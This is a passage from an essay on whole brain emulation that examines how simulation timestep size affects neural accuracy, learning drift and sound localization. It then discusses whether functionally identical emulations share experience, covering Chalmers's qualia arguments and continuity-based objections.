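Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) made this kind of comparison in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST*. They simulated the circuit beneath one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 0.3 billion synapses. Their near-exact reference was a NEST simulation in which spikes could occur between the points of the time grid. They compared it with simulations that used 0.1 ms steps, both in NEST and on SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker 2.

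SpiNNaker stores numbers less precisely than NEST and treats the synaptic current as constant during each step. Its makers designed it to run in real time with 1 ms steps. The team had to slow it to a twentieth of real time to use 0.1 ms steps on this densely connected circuit without losing spikes.

The first tests used single neurons that received random input spikes. In NEST on the grid, the neurons fired slightly late because of the rounding. On SpiNNaker, they fired slightly early, probably because it uses less precise numbers and simplifies the treatment of the current. Both errors were small with 0.1 ms steps and easy to see with 1 ms steps.

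Then they ran the whole circuit for ten seconds of model time and discarded the first second. For each of eight populations of neurons, they looked at the distribution of firing rates, the irregularity of firing and the correlations between pairs of neurons. To measure how far a distribution Q was from the reference P, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

The sum runs over the histogram bins, and D is zero if the two histograms are identical. If the neurons were split 50/50 between two bins in the reference and 60/40 in the other simulation, D would be about 0.02.

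The team also compared reference runs that differed only in their random seeds. Changing the seed alone made about as much difference as changing both the seed and the program. So at 0.1 ms, neither the grid nor SpiNNaker's coarser arithmetic had much effect on these statistics, even though the two programs made errors in opposite directions in single neurons.

This is good evidence that 0.1 ms steps can preserve the normal activity of a cortical circuit, at least in a model with simple neurons. It is weaker evidence about small biases. The runs had different random wiring as well as different programs, so an error smaller than the normal variation between circuits would have gone unnoticed. The team also didn't repeat the network runs at 0.05 ms, and the synapses had fixed strengths. As van Albada and colleagues point out, correlations between spikes drive learning at synapses, so a difference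 in correlations that is negligible over nine seconds might matter more in a circuit that learns from it for months.

### What short runs leave untested

The accuracy check of the human-scale Digital Brain, described earlier, covered only one second. Lu and colleagues judged the error small enough for fitting brain scans. The fitted model used the 1 ms step and reproduced the scans well, with an average correlation of 0.93 for a resting brain.

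This agreement doesn't show how the step size would affect anything that builds up slowly. The Digital Brain has no synapses that change through learning, so even a much longer run could not show whether 1 ms steps distort memories.

Long checks on a model this large are hardly possible at present. At the Digital Brain's fastest speed, one simulated day would take 65 days to compute. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of steps, the same day would take 260 days with 0.25 ms steps and about 178 years with 0.001 ms steps. A builder can run small learning networks for a long time and large networks for a short time, but these tests miss slow changes that appear only in a whole brain.

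### Biological noise as a yardstick

Real brains are noisy too, which suggests a standard for how much numerical error is acceptable. Synapses are a major source of this noise. According to Nolte and colleagues, a spike arriving at a synapse between two large layer 5 cells in slices of rat cortex releases transmitter only about half the time. In a living animal, the estimate for the same synapses is about 10%. Synapses also release transmitter when no spike has arrived, and ion channels open and close at random.

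In Nolte and colleagues' model, synaptic noise outweighed noise from ion channels, even in the cells where channel noise was strongest. They added artificial noise to test how large another source would have to be to make runs diverge faster, and found that it had to cause fluctuations of more than about 1 mV. London and colleagues estimated that amplified disturbances in living cortex make a neuron's potential vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV, independently of any stimulus.

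By this standard, an ordinary timestep looks harmless. In the example neuron, forward Euler's error is 0.046 mV with 0.1 ms steps, about a twentieth of the 1 mV level, and 0.48 mV with 1 ms steps, about half of it. The comparison is rough because the error is a steady one in a single neuron, while the 1 mV level is for random fluctuations in a network.

Spike times can be much more reliable than unreliable synapses would suggest. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, spike times varied considerably between repeats. When it fluctuated, more like natural input, they varied by less than a millisecond. Spike generation is therefore fairly precise, and a 1 ms timestep is larger than this variation.

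Noise levels also depend on what the brain is doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would in random firing, and often as little as is mathematically possible. A timestep error that would be undetectable against the noise of a resting cortex might be noticeable during touch.

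Nolte and colleagues found something similar in their chaotic model. They gave it input based on spikes recorded from the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, while an animal's whiskers moved. In each of 30 repeats with different noise, a small group of neurons fired at almost the same times. London and colleagues had concluded from their recordings that cortex mostly carries information in firing rates, but Nolte and colleagues think it can use both rates and precise timing. A builder who compares only firing rates at different timesteps is in effect assuming that precise timing doesn't matter, which is still in dispute.

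### Whether error below the noise is harmless

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), often called the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom use noise to define what a successful emulation has to achieve. They accept that brains are probably chaotic, so no emulation could follow one particular brain exactly for long. But noise already pushes the brain onto different paths without preventing it from having meaningful states. They therefore suggest that the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. What the emulation did would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

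This argument is strong for differences caused by chaos. If someone could restart a living brain from the same state with different molecular noise, its spikes would soon differ too, and few people would say it had become a different person in that half second. It would be odd to require an emulation to match the original brain more closely than a second run of that brain would.

NEST's developers argue that a simulation should solve its model's equations accurately even though biology is noisy. They say the careless version of the argument, that biological noise makes accuracy unnecessary, confuses the model with its simulation. If noise matters, the builder should write it into the model, where its strength is known and adjustable. Otherwise the "noise" depends on the timestep, and nobody can tell which results come from the brain model and which from the program.

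Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, makes a different objection, proposing that an emulation needs the continuous variation of analog noise. In his account, the Roadmap's argument also applies to analog devices, which use continuously varying quantities. Such a device can in principle take on infinitely many values, but physical noise makes it miss the intended one. Once the gaps between digital values are as small as these analog errors, the two kinds of device are equally accurate. Shores answers with an "argument for noise", citing research in which analog noise helped artificial neural networks learn by letting them explore new connection strengths.

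That research gives a reason to include noise, but it doesn't show that the noise has to be continuous. A digital program can add random changes far smaller than any synapse could respond to. Shores would have to show that learning depends on even smaller differences, not just that noise is useful.

His second point is more useful to a builder. He reports evidence that neural noise may be "wild", with rare extreme events and fluctuations that stay correlated over long periods. Many simulations instead add independent random kicks drawn from a bell curve, which have neither property. If Shores is right, a simulation with this kind of noise could match the brain's average variability and still miss rare events that matter. A better noise model could fix that, but a shorter timestep wouldn't.

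Shores also worries that wild noise would make an emulation drift so far from the original that it became a different person. But the original is subject to the same noise, and two futures of one brain could drift apart in the same way. This is therefore a general puzzle about copies and personal identity, not a problem with digital steps.

### Errors that add up

A more serious weakness of the argument from noise is that it compares only the sizes of numerical error and biological noise. Biological noise is largely random, so much of it cancels over time, whereas numerical error can be a bias that pushes every neuron in the same direction at every step.

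Over N events, independent random errors of typical size σ add up to about σ · √N, while a constant error b per event adds up to b · N. If b is a hundredth of σ, the two totals are about equal after 10,000 events. A synapse that receives three spikes a second reaches that number in less than an hour.

Some shared errors are easy to correct. Spikes on a grid are late on average, which has much the same effect as slightly longer transmission delays, so the builder could compensate by shortening the delays. Errors in learning are more troublesome because the synapses store them.

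If a synapse with the learning rule and 1% maximum change from the previous section joins two unrelated neurons that each fire 10 times a second, strengthening and weakening should balance on average. This leaves only a random drift, which typically reaches √(2T) percent after T seconds. But if the program counts every tie as "input first", each tie adds 1%, although the correct average change is zero. With 0.1 ms steps, a tie occurs about every 100 seconds, which adds a steady drift of 0.01 · T percent. With 1 ms steps, the steady drift is 0.1 · T percent.

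| Model time | Typical random drift | Drift from ties, 0.1 ms step | Drift from ties, 1 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 36% | 360% |
| 1 day | 416% | 864% | 8,640% |

The bias overtakes the random drift after about five and a half hours with 0.1 ms steps, and after just over three minutes with 1 ms steps. Learning rules usually limit how strong a synapse can become, and some pull it back towards a normal level, so the largest figures in the table would not occur in a sensible model. But those limits would have to counteract a constant bias that doesn't exist in the brain, and the synapse could settle at the wrong strength.

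After ten seconds, nobody could detect a bias of 0.1% in one synapse that drifts at random by 4.5%. But the average over a million independent synapses drifts at random by only about 0.0045%, so the bias would be obvious in that average. Halving the timestep would also halve the bias, which would identify the timestep as the cause. A short run can therefore reveal some slow errors if the synapses can learn and the builder compares their average strength as well as their activity.

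### Locating a sound

An emulated person might lose the ability to locate sounds precisely if the emulation uses an ordinary timestep. People locate low-pitched sounds partly by the difference in arrival time between the two ears. For a sound directly to one side, this difference is about 0.7 ms. Under good conditions, practised listeners can detect a difference of roughly 0.01 ms, a tenth of a 0.1 ms timestep. This corresponds to moving a sound in front of them by about one degree.

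Suppose a spike from the left ear should occur at 5.03 ms and one from the right ear at 5.04 ms. A program with a 0.1 ms grid records both at 5.1 ms, so the 0.01 ms difference disappears. If the spikes should occur at 5.095 and 5.105 ms, the program records them at 5.1 and 5.2 ms, so the difference becomes ten times too large.

These errors might still average out. If spikes fall at random points within the steps, nine pairs in ten lose the difference and one in ten exaggerates it tenfold, so the average is right. The brain has to combine many spikes anyway, since the timing of single spikes in the auditory nerve varies by much more than 10 microseconds. Biological noise helps because it spreads the spikes over different parts of the step. A steady 500 Hz tone has a period of 2 ms, which is exactly 20 steps. Without noise, every spike could therefore fall at the same point in a step, and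 every pair would have the same error.

Errors from rounding transmission delays are harder to average away. On one long-standing account, which is disputed for mammals, some neurons detect the direction of a sound by comparing signals travelling from the two ears along paths with different delays. If the delays are 1.04 and 1.06 ms, a program that rounds to the nearest 0.1 ms uses 1.0 and 1.1 ms. This increases the difference from 0.02 to 0.1 ms, so the neuron responds best to a sound about nine degrees away from the original direction. Listening for longer doesn't correct the error, because every spike passes through the same wrong delays.

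The emulated brain's average firing rates could look normal even if long timesteps made it worse at telling where sounds come from. To find out, the builder would have to run the emulation with steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 ms, play sounds from slightly different directions, and measure the smallest change in direction the emulated listener can detect at each step size. If shorter steps helped, the builder could use much shorter steps in the early hearing circuits than in the rest of the brain.

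## Inferring the same experience from the same function

Suppose a builder finds that an emulated person behaves, learns and remembers the same with 0.1 ms steps as with 0.001 ms steps. The person's experience might still differ. The best-known argument against this possibility comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was writing about neurons and silicon chips rather than timesteps. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain and in corresponding states, have the same kind of experience. The "qualia" in the title are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

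Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that a functional duplicate without experience is conceivable, but argues that such a duplicate in the actual world would lead to very implausible results.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers's first argument assumes that the principle is false and follows the consequences:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have exactly a person's functional organization and no experience at all.
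2. A surgeon could then turn the person into that system by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. The functional organization would stay the same throughout.
3. Along the way, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, a whole field of experience would depend on a single neuron, or even a few molecules. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
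5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers names Joe, who sees pale pink but sincerely says that he sees bright red. Joe complains of a throbbing headache and feels only a twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon system probably does have experience.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes with horror that he is going blind while his voice calmly reports seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could correspond to this horror, because a new belief requires some change in how the brain works, and the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. Some real patients believe they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

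### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon duplicate has experience, it might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers's second argument addresses this possibility:

1. Suppose that the duplicate does see blue where the person sees red.
2. Convert the person in ten stages, a tenth of the brain at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to bridge the gap, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference.
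3. Take the circuit that changes at that stage, install the silicon version next to the neural one, and add a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch then changes the person's experience, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colors "dance".
5. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person notices nothing, even when paying full attention.
6. It is extremely implausible that someone rational and attentive could miss such a change. The duplicate therefore probably sees red too.

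The switch replaces only a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, someone could say that each flip creates a new person, who would therefore notice no change.

### Switching a person between step sizes

An emulation allows a similar experiment without surgery. Suppose that colors look paler to the emulated person with 0.1 ms steps than with 0.001 ms steps, although the person functions the same with both. The builder pauses the program between updates, keeps every potential, synaptic strength and spike in transit, and continues with the other step size. The person looks at a red apple while the builder switches back and forth every few seconds. If function is the same, the person keeps saying that the apple looks the same and doesn't notice its color changing, even while looking straight at it.

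Switching the whole brain at once exceeds Chalmers's limit of a tenth of the system. But neurons in one simulation can have different timesteps, as long as they exchange spikes on schedule. Chalmers suggests that color experience may depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex, so the builder could switch only that area and leave the regions responsible for judgment and speech at 0.001 ms.

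Chalmers adds that if experience depended on details below the level of function, everyone's experience might already be changing without their noticing, because the molecules in a living brain change constantly. A similar argument applies to emulations with adaptive timesteps, which shorten during a spike and lengthen afterwards. If step length itself affected experience, the emulated person's experience would fluctuate many times a second, and they could never find out.

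### The same dispositions, but not the same history

Flipping the switch in Chalmers's example doesn't change what the brain does next, but changing an emulation's timestep does. Brain networks are chaotic, so a run switched to 0.1 ms steps soon has different spikes from one left at 0.001 ms. The person might, by chance, scratch their nose or remark that the apple looks odd in only one of the runs.

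"Same function" therefore has to mean the same dispositions. In any given situation, the person must have the same probability of each thought, judgment and action with either step size. Chalmers's own example needs this reading too, unless the silicon chips copy neurons exactly.

The builder can test this by making 1,000 real switches and 1,000 sham ones, in which the step size stays the same, and asking the person after each one whether anything changed. The sham switches are needed because people sometimes say yes when nothing has happened. If the person says yes 20 times after sham switches and about as often after real ones, they can't detect the switch. Each count typically varies by four or five by chance, so 60 yeses after real switches would be strong evidence that function had changed.

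In another paper, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers considers the objection that thought might depend on continuous quantities, which a computation in discrete steps would miss. He says that his framework could be extended to cover them, first by allowing the parts of a system to take any real number as their state, and then by replacing the steps with differential equations. But he thinks this is unnecessary because the brain's noise would wash out any dependence on, say, the tenth decimal place, which is much the same reason Sandberg and Bostrom give.

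This reply has the same weakness as theirs. A steady bias could change the person's dispositions over months, and a functionalist would then expect their experience to change too. The theoretical neuroscientist Eliasmith also argues that noise and discrete steps can describe chaotic neural processes well, but only up to a limit that depends on the step size.

### How closely function has to match

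Chalmers considers a description of a system's functional organization fine-grained enough if it determines the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, and that a coarser level might be too. A builder can use this to decide which parts to copy, but must also decide how finely to divide time in the rules connecting those parts.

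In 0.1 ms, an emulation with 0.001 ms steps goes through 100 states, while one with 0.1 ms steps goes through a single state. Their organizations differ if every state has to match, but are the same if the emulations are compared only every 0.1 ms and 100 short steps lead to the same result as one long step. For the leaky example neuron with its 10 ms time constant, exact integration meets this condition between spikes, since multiplying by e^(−0.0001) a hundred times is the same as multiplying by e^(−0.01) once. With forward Euler, the results differ slightly, because the factor is about 0.99005 for the 100 short steps and 0.99 for the long one. If the states at 0.1 ms intervals are enough to determine what the person is disposed to do, the states in between matter no more than the positions of individual molecules in a neuron.

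The calculation method might also matter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a functionalism that considers only which outputs follow from which inputs and one that also considers the algorithm. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different procedures, and on the second view that difference could matter. Forward Euler and Runge-Kutta are also different procedures, so someone might conclude that experience depends on the integration method.

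This conclusion rests on confusing the brain's algorithm with the program's arithmetic. The brain's algorithm, if it has one, consists of neurons affecting each other. Runge-Kutta is the integration method the program uses to calculate what one neuron does next. Chalmers allows a replacement part to work in any way internally, as long as it responds correctly to its inputs, so the integration method matters only if it changes how neurons respond. A time grid can matter more directly, because it can change the order in which signals reach a neuron.

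Matching behavior is not enough on this second view. Kanai and Ma point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) that a giant lookup table could store the right response to every possible series of inputs without containing anything like a brain. They also require that disturbing one internal part of a simulation affect the other parts as it would in the original. A builder comparing two step sizes would therefore need to run the earlier test of silencing the same neurons at each step size. Kanai and Ma leave it to theories of consciousness to specify which internal parts matter, so their account does not by itself give a maximum timestep.

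### Lengthening the step until function fails

Function must eventually fail if the builder keeps lengthening the step. The table shows three effects in a simple grid program, where a neuron can fire at most once per step and has a refractory period of 2 ms. The third column is for a signal crossing ten connections in a row, each with a delay of 1.5 ms that the program rounds up to whole steps. The last column shows how often two unrelated neurons, each firing 10 times a second, fire in the same step, which leaves a learning rule without information about which fired first.

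| Timestep | Highest possible firing rate | Time to cross ten connections | Spikes in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 ms | 500 per second | 15 ms | about one every 3 hours |
| 0.1 ms | 500 per second | 15 ms | one every 100 seconds |
| 1 ms | 500 per second | 20 ms | one every 10 seconds |
| 10 ms | 100 per second | 100 ms | one per second |
| 100 ms | 10 per second | 1,000 ms | ten per second |

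With timesteps between 0.001 and 0.1 ms, little changes except the most time-sensitive abilities, such as locating sounds, and slow drifts in learning. At 10 ms, learning from the order of spikes mostly fails, because one step covers half of the 20 ms over which that order matters. Brain rhythms faster than 50 cycles a second also become impossible, since each cycle needs at least one step with spikes and one without. At 100 ms, a signal takes a second to cross ten connections. The person could not catch a ball or follow speech, in which several syllables arrive every second. The network would probably stop doing anything useful at timesteps well below 100 ms.

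All these failures change what the person can do, so tests can detect them. A functionalist can say experience deteriorates along with function, and has no reason to suppose it deteriorates earlier. Chalmers makes a similar point about falling asleep, when experience and the ability to respond and judge fade together.

Function can also fail abruptly, as when the timestep exceeds forward Euler's stability limit, which is 20 ms for a membrane with a 10 ms time constant. If the person's experience ended at that point, the laws of nature would not have to contain the kind of jump Chalmers finds implausible, because a tiny change in the timestep would have caused a huge change in function.

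Chalmers argues that the same function gives the same experience. His argument doesn't cover what happens to experience once function has changed, including how much would remain if function were damaged. The person's reports also become less reliable, because a step long enough to damage perception may damage judgment too.

### Counting to ten in *Permutation City*

A well-known fictional experiment seems to go much further than 100 ms. In Egan's (1994) novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham makes an emulated duplicate of himself, called a Copy. While the Copy counts to ten, at about one number per second, Durham changes the model's "time resolution" from the standard 1 ms to 5, 10, 20 and 50 ms, and eventually to 10,000 ms. A second Copy receives the same sights and sounds at the standard resolution, and neither knows which one he is.

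At 200 ms, the Copy has a wave of nausea, but when he moves his hand back and forth in front of his face, the motion looks smooth. He feels giddy by the end but notices no other difference. Durham later tells him that he and the control are still identical, and that the few small differences between them have died away.

In these trials, the "time resolution" is how often the program produces a complete description of the Copy's brain. Between descriptions, the program still computes huge numbers of partial results, and each new description includes the effects of everything that would have happened in the meantime. The trials therefore do not test a coarser calculation. If the calculation itself used a timestep of 10,000 ms, the whole count would fall within a single update, and there would be no process of counting.

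In *The Dust Theory*, a later set of answers to readers' questions, Egan says that skipping ten seconds without computing thousands of intermediate states would almost certainly be impossible. He also agrees that the experiments "prove nothing", because the Copy's final state is a foregone conclusion. The Copy would have said the same things and had the same memories even if he had experienced nothing between the complete descriptions. The Copy worries about this himself while prodding a cut on his arm, since remembering pain is not the same as feeling it. If he had reported a difference that the control did not, it would have shown that the new way of calculating had changed his function.

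Small differences would also matter more than they do in the novel. Doing the same calculations in a different order changes the rounding, and in a chaotic brain model even that would soon give the two Copies different spikes, so Durham could only compare the statistics of their spikes.

Asking a person switched between step sizes whether their experience changed would be equally uninformative. Chalmers predicts that if someone tried the switch on him, he would report no change and become even more convinced that function determines experience. His opponents predict the same report, so it could not settle the dispute. Chalmers's argument depends on the premise that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in experience.

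### Whether a change could go unnoticed

Schwitzgebel (2010) rejects that premise in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the parts of the brain responsible for it receive exactly the same signals before and after the switch. A commenter on his post defends Chalmers by pointing out that he claims only that such a case is wildly implausible, not logically impossible.

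That still leaves the question of why it is implausible. When people notice a light turn from red to blue, the signals from their eyes and much of their brain activity change too. Nobody has observed how well introspection works when experience changes but function doesn't. Someone who distrusts a fully silicon person's reports about their experience also has little reason to trust Joe's, which come from the same functional organization.

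The premise is therefore weaker than it first seems, but rejecting it is harder to justify for a change of timestep than for a change from neurons to silicon. People who reject silicon minds can point to the difference in material. Changing the timestep from 0.001 to 0.1 ms leaves the chips the same and alters only how the program calculates. Someone who accepts that the person has experience at 0.001 ms needs a reason to think that 0.1 ms would change it, beyond the mere possibility that it could do so without anyone noticing. The switching case won't persuade those who think that no digital computer can have experience, because on their view there is no experience to change at either timestep.

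The argument also leaves room for slight changes. Chalmers admits that a shift from dark red to a barely different red could go unnoticed, as could a change at the edge of vision where the person isn't paying attention. He finds it odd that only these changes would be possible, but can't rule them out. The principle also doesn't guarantee that a computer can have a brain's functional organization. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organization.

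### A replay that leaves the brain alone

A more basic objection is that computation may not determine experience at all. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) support this objection in *Does neural computation feel like something?* with a simulation of five neurons. Each neuron receives input from three of the others, and two input nodes respond to light. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one node and makes a single neuron fire. The five neurons stand in for whatever computation a functionalist believes is enough for seeing green, and need not be conscious themselves.

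Gidon and colleagues recorded the potential of every neuron during green light. They then replayed the recording through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's potential with a target value and injects whatever current is needed to keep the two equal. The result depended on the light:

| Light during the replay | What the clamp did | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Supplied all the missing input | Fired as for green |
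| Red | Supplied the input missing from one node | Fired as for green |
| Green | Injected no current | Fired as for green |

In the last case, the neurons affect each other just as they would without the clamp. But with the clamp, they would have done the same thing whatever the light had been, so the network no longer distinguishes green from red. A functionalist who defines a computation partly by what the system would do with other inputs has to say that the computation has changed, and perhaps the experience too. Gidon and colleagues find it paradoxical that a device could alter experience without altering any brain activity.

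Many functionalists would accept that the computation has changed. Chalmers says that a system carries out a computation only if it would also make the right transitions from states that never occur. Kanai and Ma likewise say that matching a single actual run is not enough. On these accounts, the clamp makes a physical difference even when it injects no current, because it monitors every neuron and can override any of them. Similarly, an empty bridge's strength depends on how it would behave under a heavy load.

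But strength is a capacity, whereas seeing green seems to happen at a particular time. It is hard to see why that event should depend on what a device would have done under a different light. The replay also creates a problem for anyone who relies on dancing qualia. If someone turns the clamp on and off while the light stays green, the neurons do the same thing throughout, so the subject won't notice if her experience changes. A functionalist can reply that the clamped subject isn't judging the color, because she would report green whatever she was looking at. This avoids the inconsistency, but then whether she is making a judgment depends on a device that is doing nothing to her neurons.

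A forum post inspired by Egan's novel, *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, describes a more extreme replay. A computer saves the complete state of an emulated mind at every timestep, then loads the saved states from disk in order instead of calculating them. The author tentatively thinks that this mind would still be conscious, but is much less sure about the same data lying unused on a disk. By Chalmers's standard, the playback does not carry out the mind's computation, because changing a neuron's potential in one saved state would not affect the next one loaded. In a working emulation, each state causes the next, so the same change would alter the next state, whatever the step size.

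An emulated person would be a much better subject for the replay than a living one. In a living brain, molecular noise would never repeat exactly, so the clamp would have to intervene constantly. An emulation can repeat a run exactly if it starts from the same state, receives the same input, and uses the same random numbers and timestep. If the recording were made at 0.1 ms and the emulation ran at 0.05 ms, the potentials would soon differ and the clamp would have to inject current.

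The replay does not suggest that longer steps are worse for experience. Unclamped emulations with 0.001 ms and 0.1 ms steps would each respond differently if shown red light instead. If Gidon and colleagues are right that computation doesn't determine experience, then matching function can't guarantee the same experience with either step.

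## Whether experience requires continuous physical change

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that experience depends on continuous physical change, and that a digital emulation could therefore pass every behavioral test and still feel nothing.

### Fekete and Edelman on a computer that simulates neurons

Fekete and Edelman (2012), in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, start from the belief of defenders of machine consciousness that a machine's mental life depends only on its formal organization, not on its material. They ask where in the machine this organization is. Matter has structure on many scales of time and space, so a defender needs a principled reason for choosing one. The organization also has to fit the physical machine, and the machine itself has to determine that fit, because whether something has a mental life can't depend on how an observer chooses to describe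 it.

They then apply these conditions to a digital computer simulating a network of neurons and conclude that it matches the network only partially. It can't have some essential properties of real neuronal systems or some fundamental properties of experience. In their view, if machines can be conscious at all, they must be dynamical systems that are continuous in time, open and analog. A digital computer doesn't meet these requirements because it moves between separate states and represents quantities by digits.

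The Digital Brain shows why the match is only partial. Each of its one-millisecond steps takes roughly 70 million processor ticks. At the end of a step, the computer's memory contains the state of the whole network at one moment of model time. During the other ticks, it contains partial sums, and some neurons' potentials may have been updated while others have not. Anyone who describes the computer as a network of neurons picks out about one physical state in 70 million and ignores the rest. In a brain, every neuron has a potential at every moment, and that potential affects what happens next.

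A shorter timestep wouldn't improve this match. With steps of 0.1 ms, the computer would pass through ten times as many complete network states per simulated second, but also ten times as many incomplete ones.

Campero and colleagues give a simpler illustration of the worry about observers. A circuit outputs five volts only when both of its inputs are at five volts. It computes "and" if five volts stands for 1, or "or" if five volts stands for 0, and nothing in the circuit determines which it stands for.

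A functionalist can reply that relabeling the voltages doesn't change what causes what in the simulated network. This seems a good answer to the worry about observers. It doesn't remove the incomplete states, but functionalists already ignore many physical details of brains.

Openness is easier to provide than continuity, at least if it means exchanging signals with the surroundings. The simulated fly took in smells and moved its body while the program ran. But signals could enter the simulated brain only at each timestep, so someone who finds this kind of openness inadequate is again asking for continuity.

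### Biological computationalism

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), Milinkovic and Aru defend a related position that they call biological computationalism. They agree with functionalists that brains compute, but think that brains compute in a way that digital computers don't, and that consciousness may depend on this kind of computation. Milinkovic describes three of its features in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*.

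Biological computation is hybrid, meaning that continuous processes and discrete events constantly affect each other. A neuron's spike is a discrete event, but changing voltages and chemical gradients lead up to it, and it changes them in turn. The neuron equation with its threshold rule is also hybrid, but the program that solves it only approximates the continuous part. Milinkovic contrasts this with brains, where computational time is the same as physical time.

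Milinkovic and Aru also describe the brain's computation as scale-inseparable. They find no layer in the brain that hides the levels below it, the way a computer has a layer that hides its transistors from software. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarizes their view that changing activity at any scale, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, alters the entire computation. This challenges the definition of emulation, which lets a builder choose a level of detail and leave out everything below it.

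Finally, limits on energy shape what a brain computes. Milinkovic gives the example of a kind of neuron that never spikes but passes on a smoothly varying potential. Such a signal can carry more information per second than a train of spikes, and uses less energy. A program can include a variable for each cell's energy supply, but a low value would not leave the computer short of electricity.

Milinkovic and Aru think that consciousness might also be possible outside carbon-based life, in other materials, if they were organized in the same way.

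Milinkovic and Aru's argument is weakest where it moves from how brains compute to what experience needs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they appeal to features of experience, such as its unity and its coherence over time, but don't fully establish that experience consists in this kind of computation. The three features of brain computation might just be how evolution happened to build conscious systems. A brain with little energy to spare benefits from reusing the same processes at several scales, whether or not that has anything to do with experience.

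Objections of this kind often conflate three claims that have different consequences for choosing a timestep. The first is that no digital computer could calculate what a brain does. The second is that a computer could approximate it, but experience requires continuous physical change. The third is that experience requires quantities to be represented in analog form, which is possible without continuity.

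### Dynamics that no program can calculate

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding goes beyond anything a program can do. The argument, which Campero and colleagues trace to Penrose and John Lucas, relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system powerful enough to express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Yet people can see that many such systems are consistent. The usual reply is that people see this only for systems they understand, and nobody understands a formal system that describes their whole mind.

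If Penrose were right, the emulated person would fail at something the original could do. A builder could therefore find evidence for his claim by testing behavior, but such tests could not support the claim that experience needs continuity for its own sake.

A more general argument comes from mathematics. As Campero and colleagues report, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can compute. A solution is computable if some program can calculate it to any chosen accuracy. In 1979, Pour-El and Richards constructed an ordinary differential equation that a program can evaluate at every point, but whose solutions are all uncomputable. In 1981, they showed that under the three-dimensional wave equation, a wave that starts in a computable state can develop into one that is not computable.

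These theorems show that a computable law and a computable starting state don't guarantee a computable future. Showing that brains obey equations therefore doesn't prove that computers can simulate them.

But the theorems don't show that brains are among the exceptions. The 1979 equation allows several futures from the same starting point. When an equation of this type has only one solution, a program can compute it. The usual neuron equations, including Hodgkin and Huxley's, have only one solution between spikes if the input is reasonably well-behaved. The wave example needs a starting wave with infinitely many ever finer wrinkles. In warm, wet tissue, the random motion of molecules would blur wrinkles that small.

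No program can decide in every case whether a neuron's potential exactly reaches the firing threshold or stops just short of it, because the answer may depend on infinitely many digits. A noisy neuron can't reliably distinguish the two cases either, so it is hard to see how a brain could use the difference.

Real brains might depend on some physical process that the neuron equations omit and that nobody can compute. Campero and colleagues leave open whether they do, and whether consciousness would need such a process.

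Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose argument Campero and colleagues also summarize, hold that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, which digital computers can at best approximate. But computing an exact chaotic path is mathematically possible, even though it would take more computation than any builder would use. If an error doubles every 10 ms, as in the earlier example, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a second. Following the exact path for each additional second therefore requires about 30 more digits of precision, along with more accurate integration. A minute would take about 1,800 digits.

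Shorter timesteps improve a simulation of a chaotic system for a limited time. If the system is uncomputable, shorter steps might still bring the result closer to the right answer, but no program could calculate how short they must be to reach a given accuracy.

### Continuity for its own sake

Even if a program can approximate a brain as closely as anyone likes, someone may still think that experience requires a process that is actually continuous.

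On this view, no timestep is short enough to produce experience. An emulation with 0.1 ms steps has 10,000 moments in each simulated second, and one with 0.001 ms steps has a million. A continuous second has infinitely many, and halving the step never produces a continuum. A shorter step may help the emulated person think and remember properly, but it would bring them no closer to having experience. The objection applies to all digital computation, but the analog chips mentioned earlier could meet it because they have no timestep.

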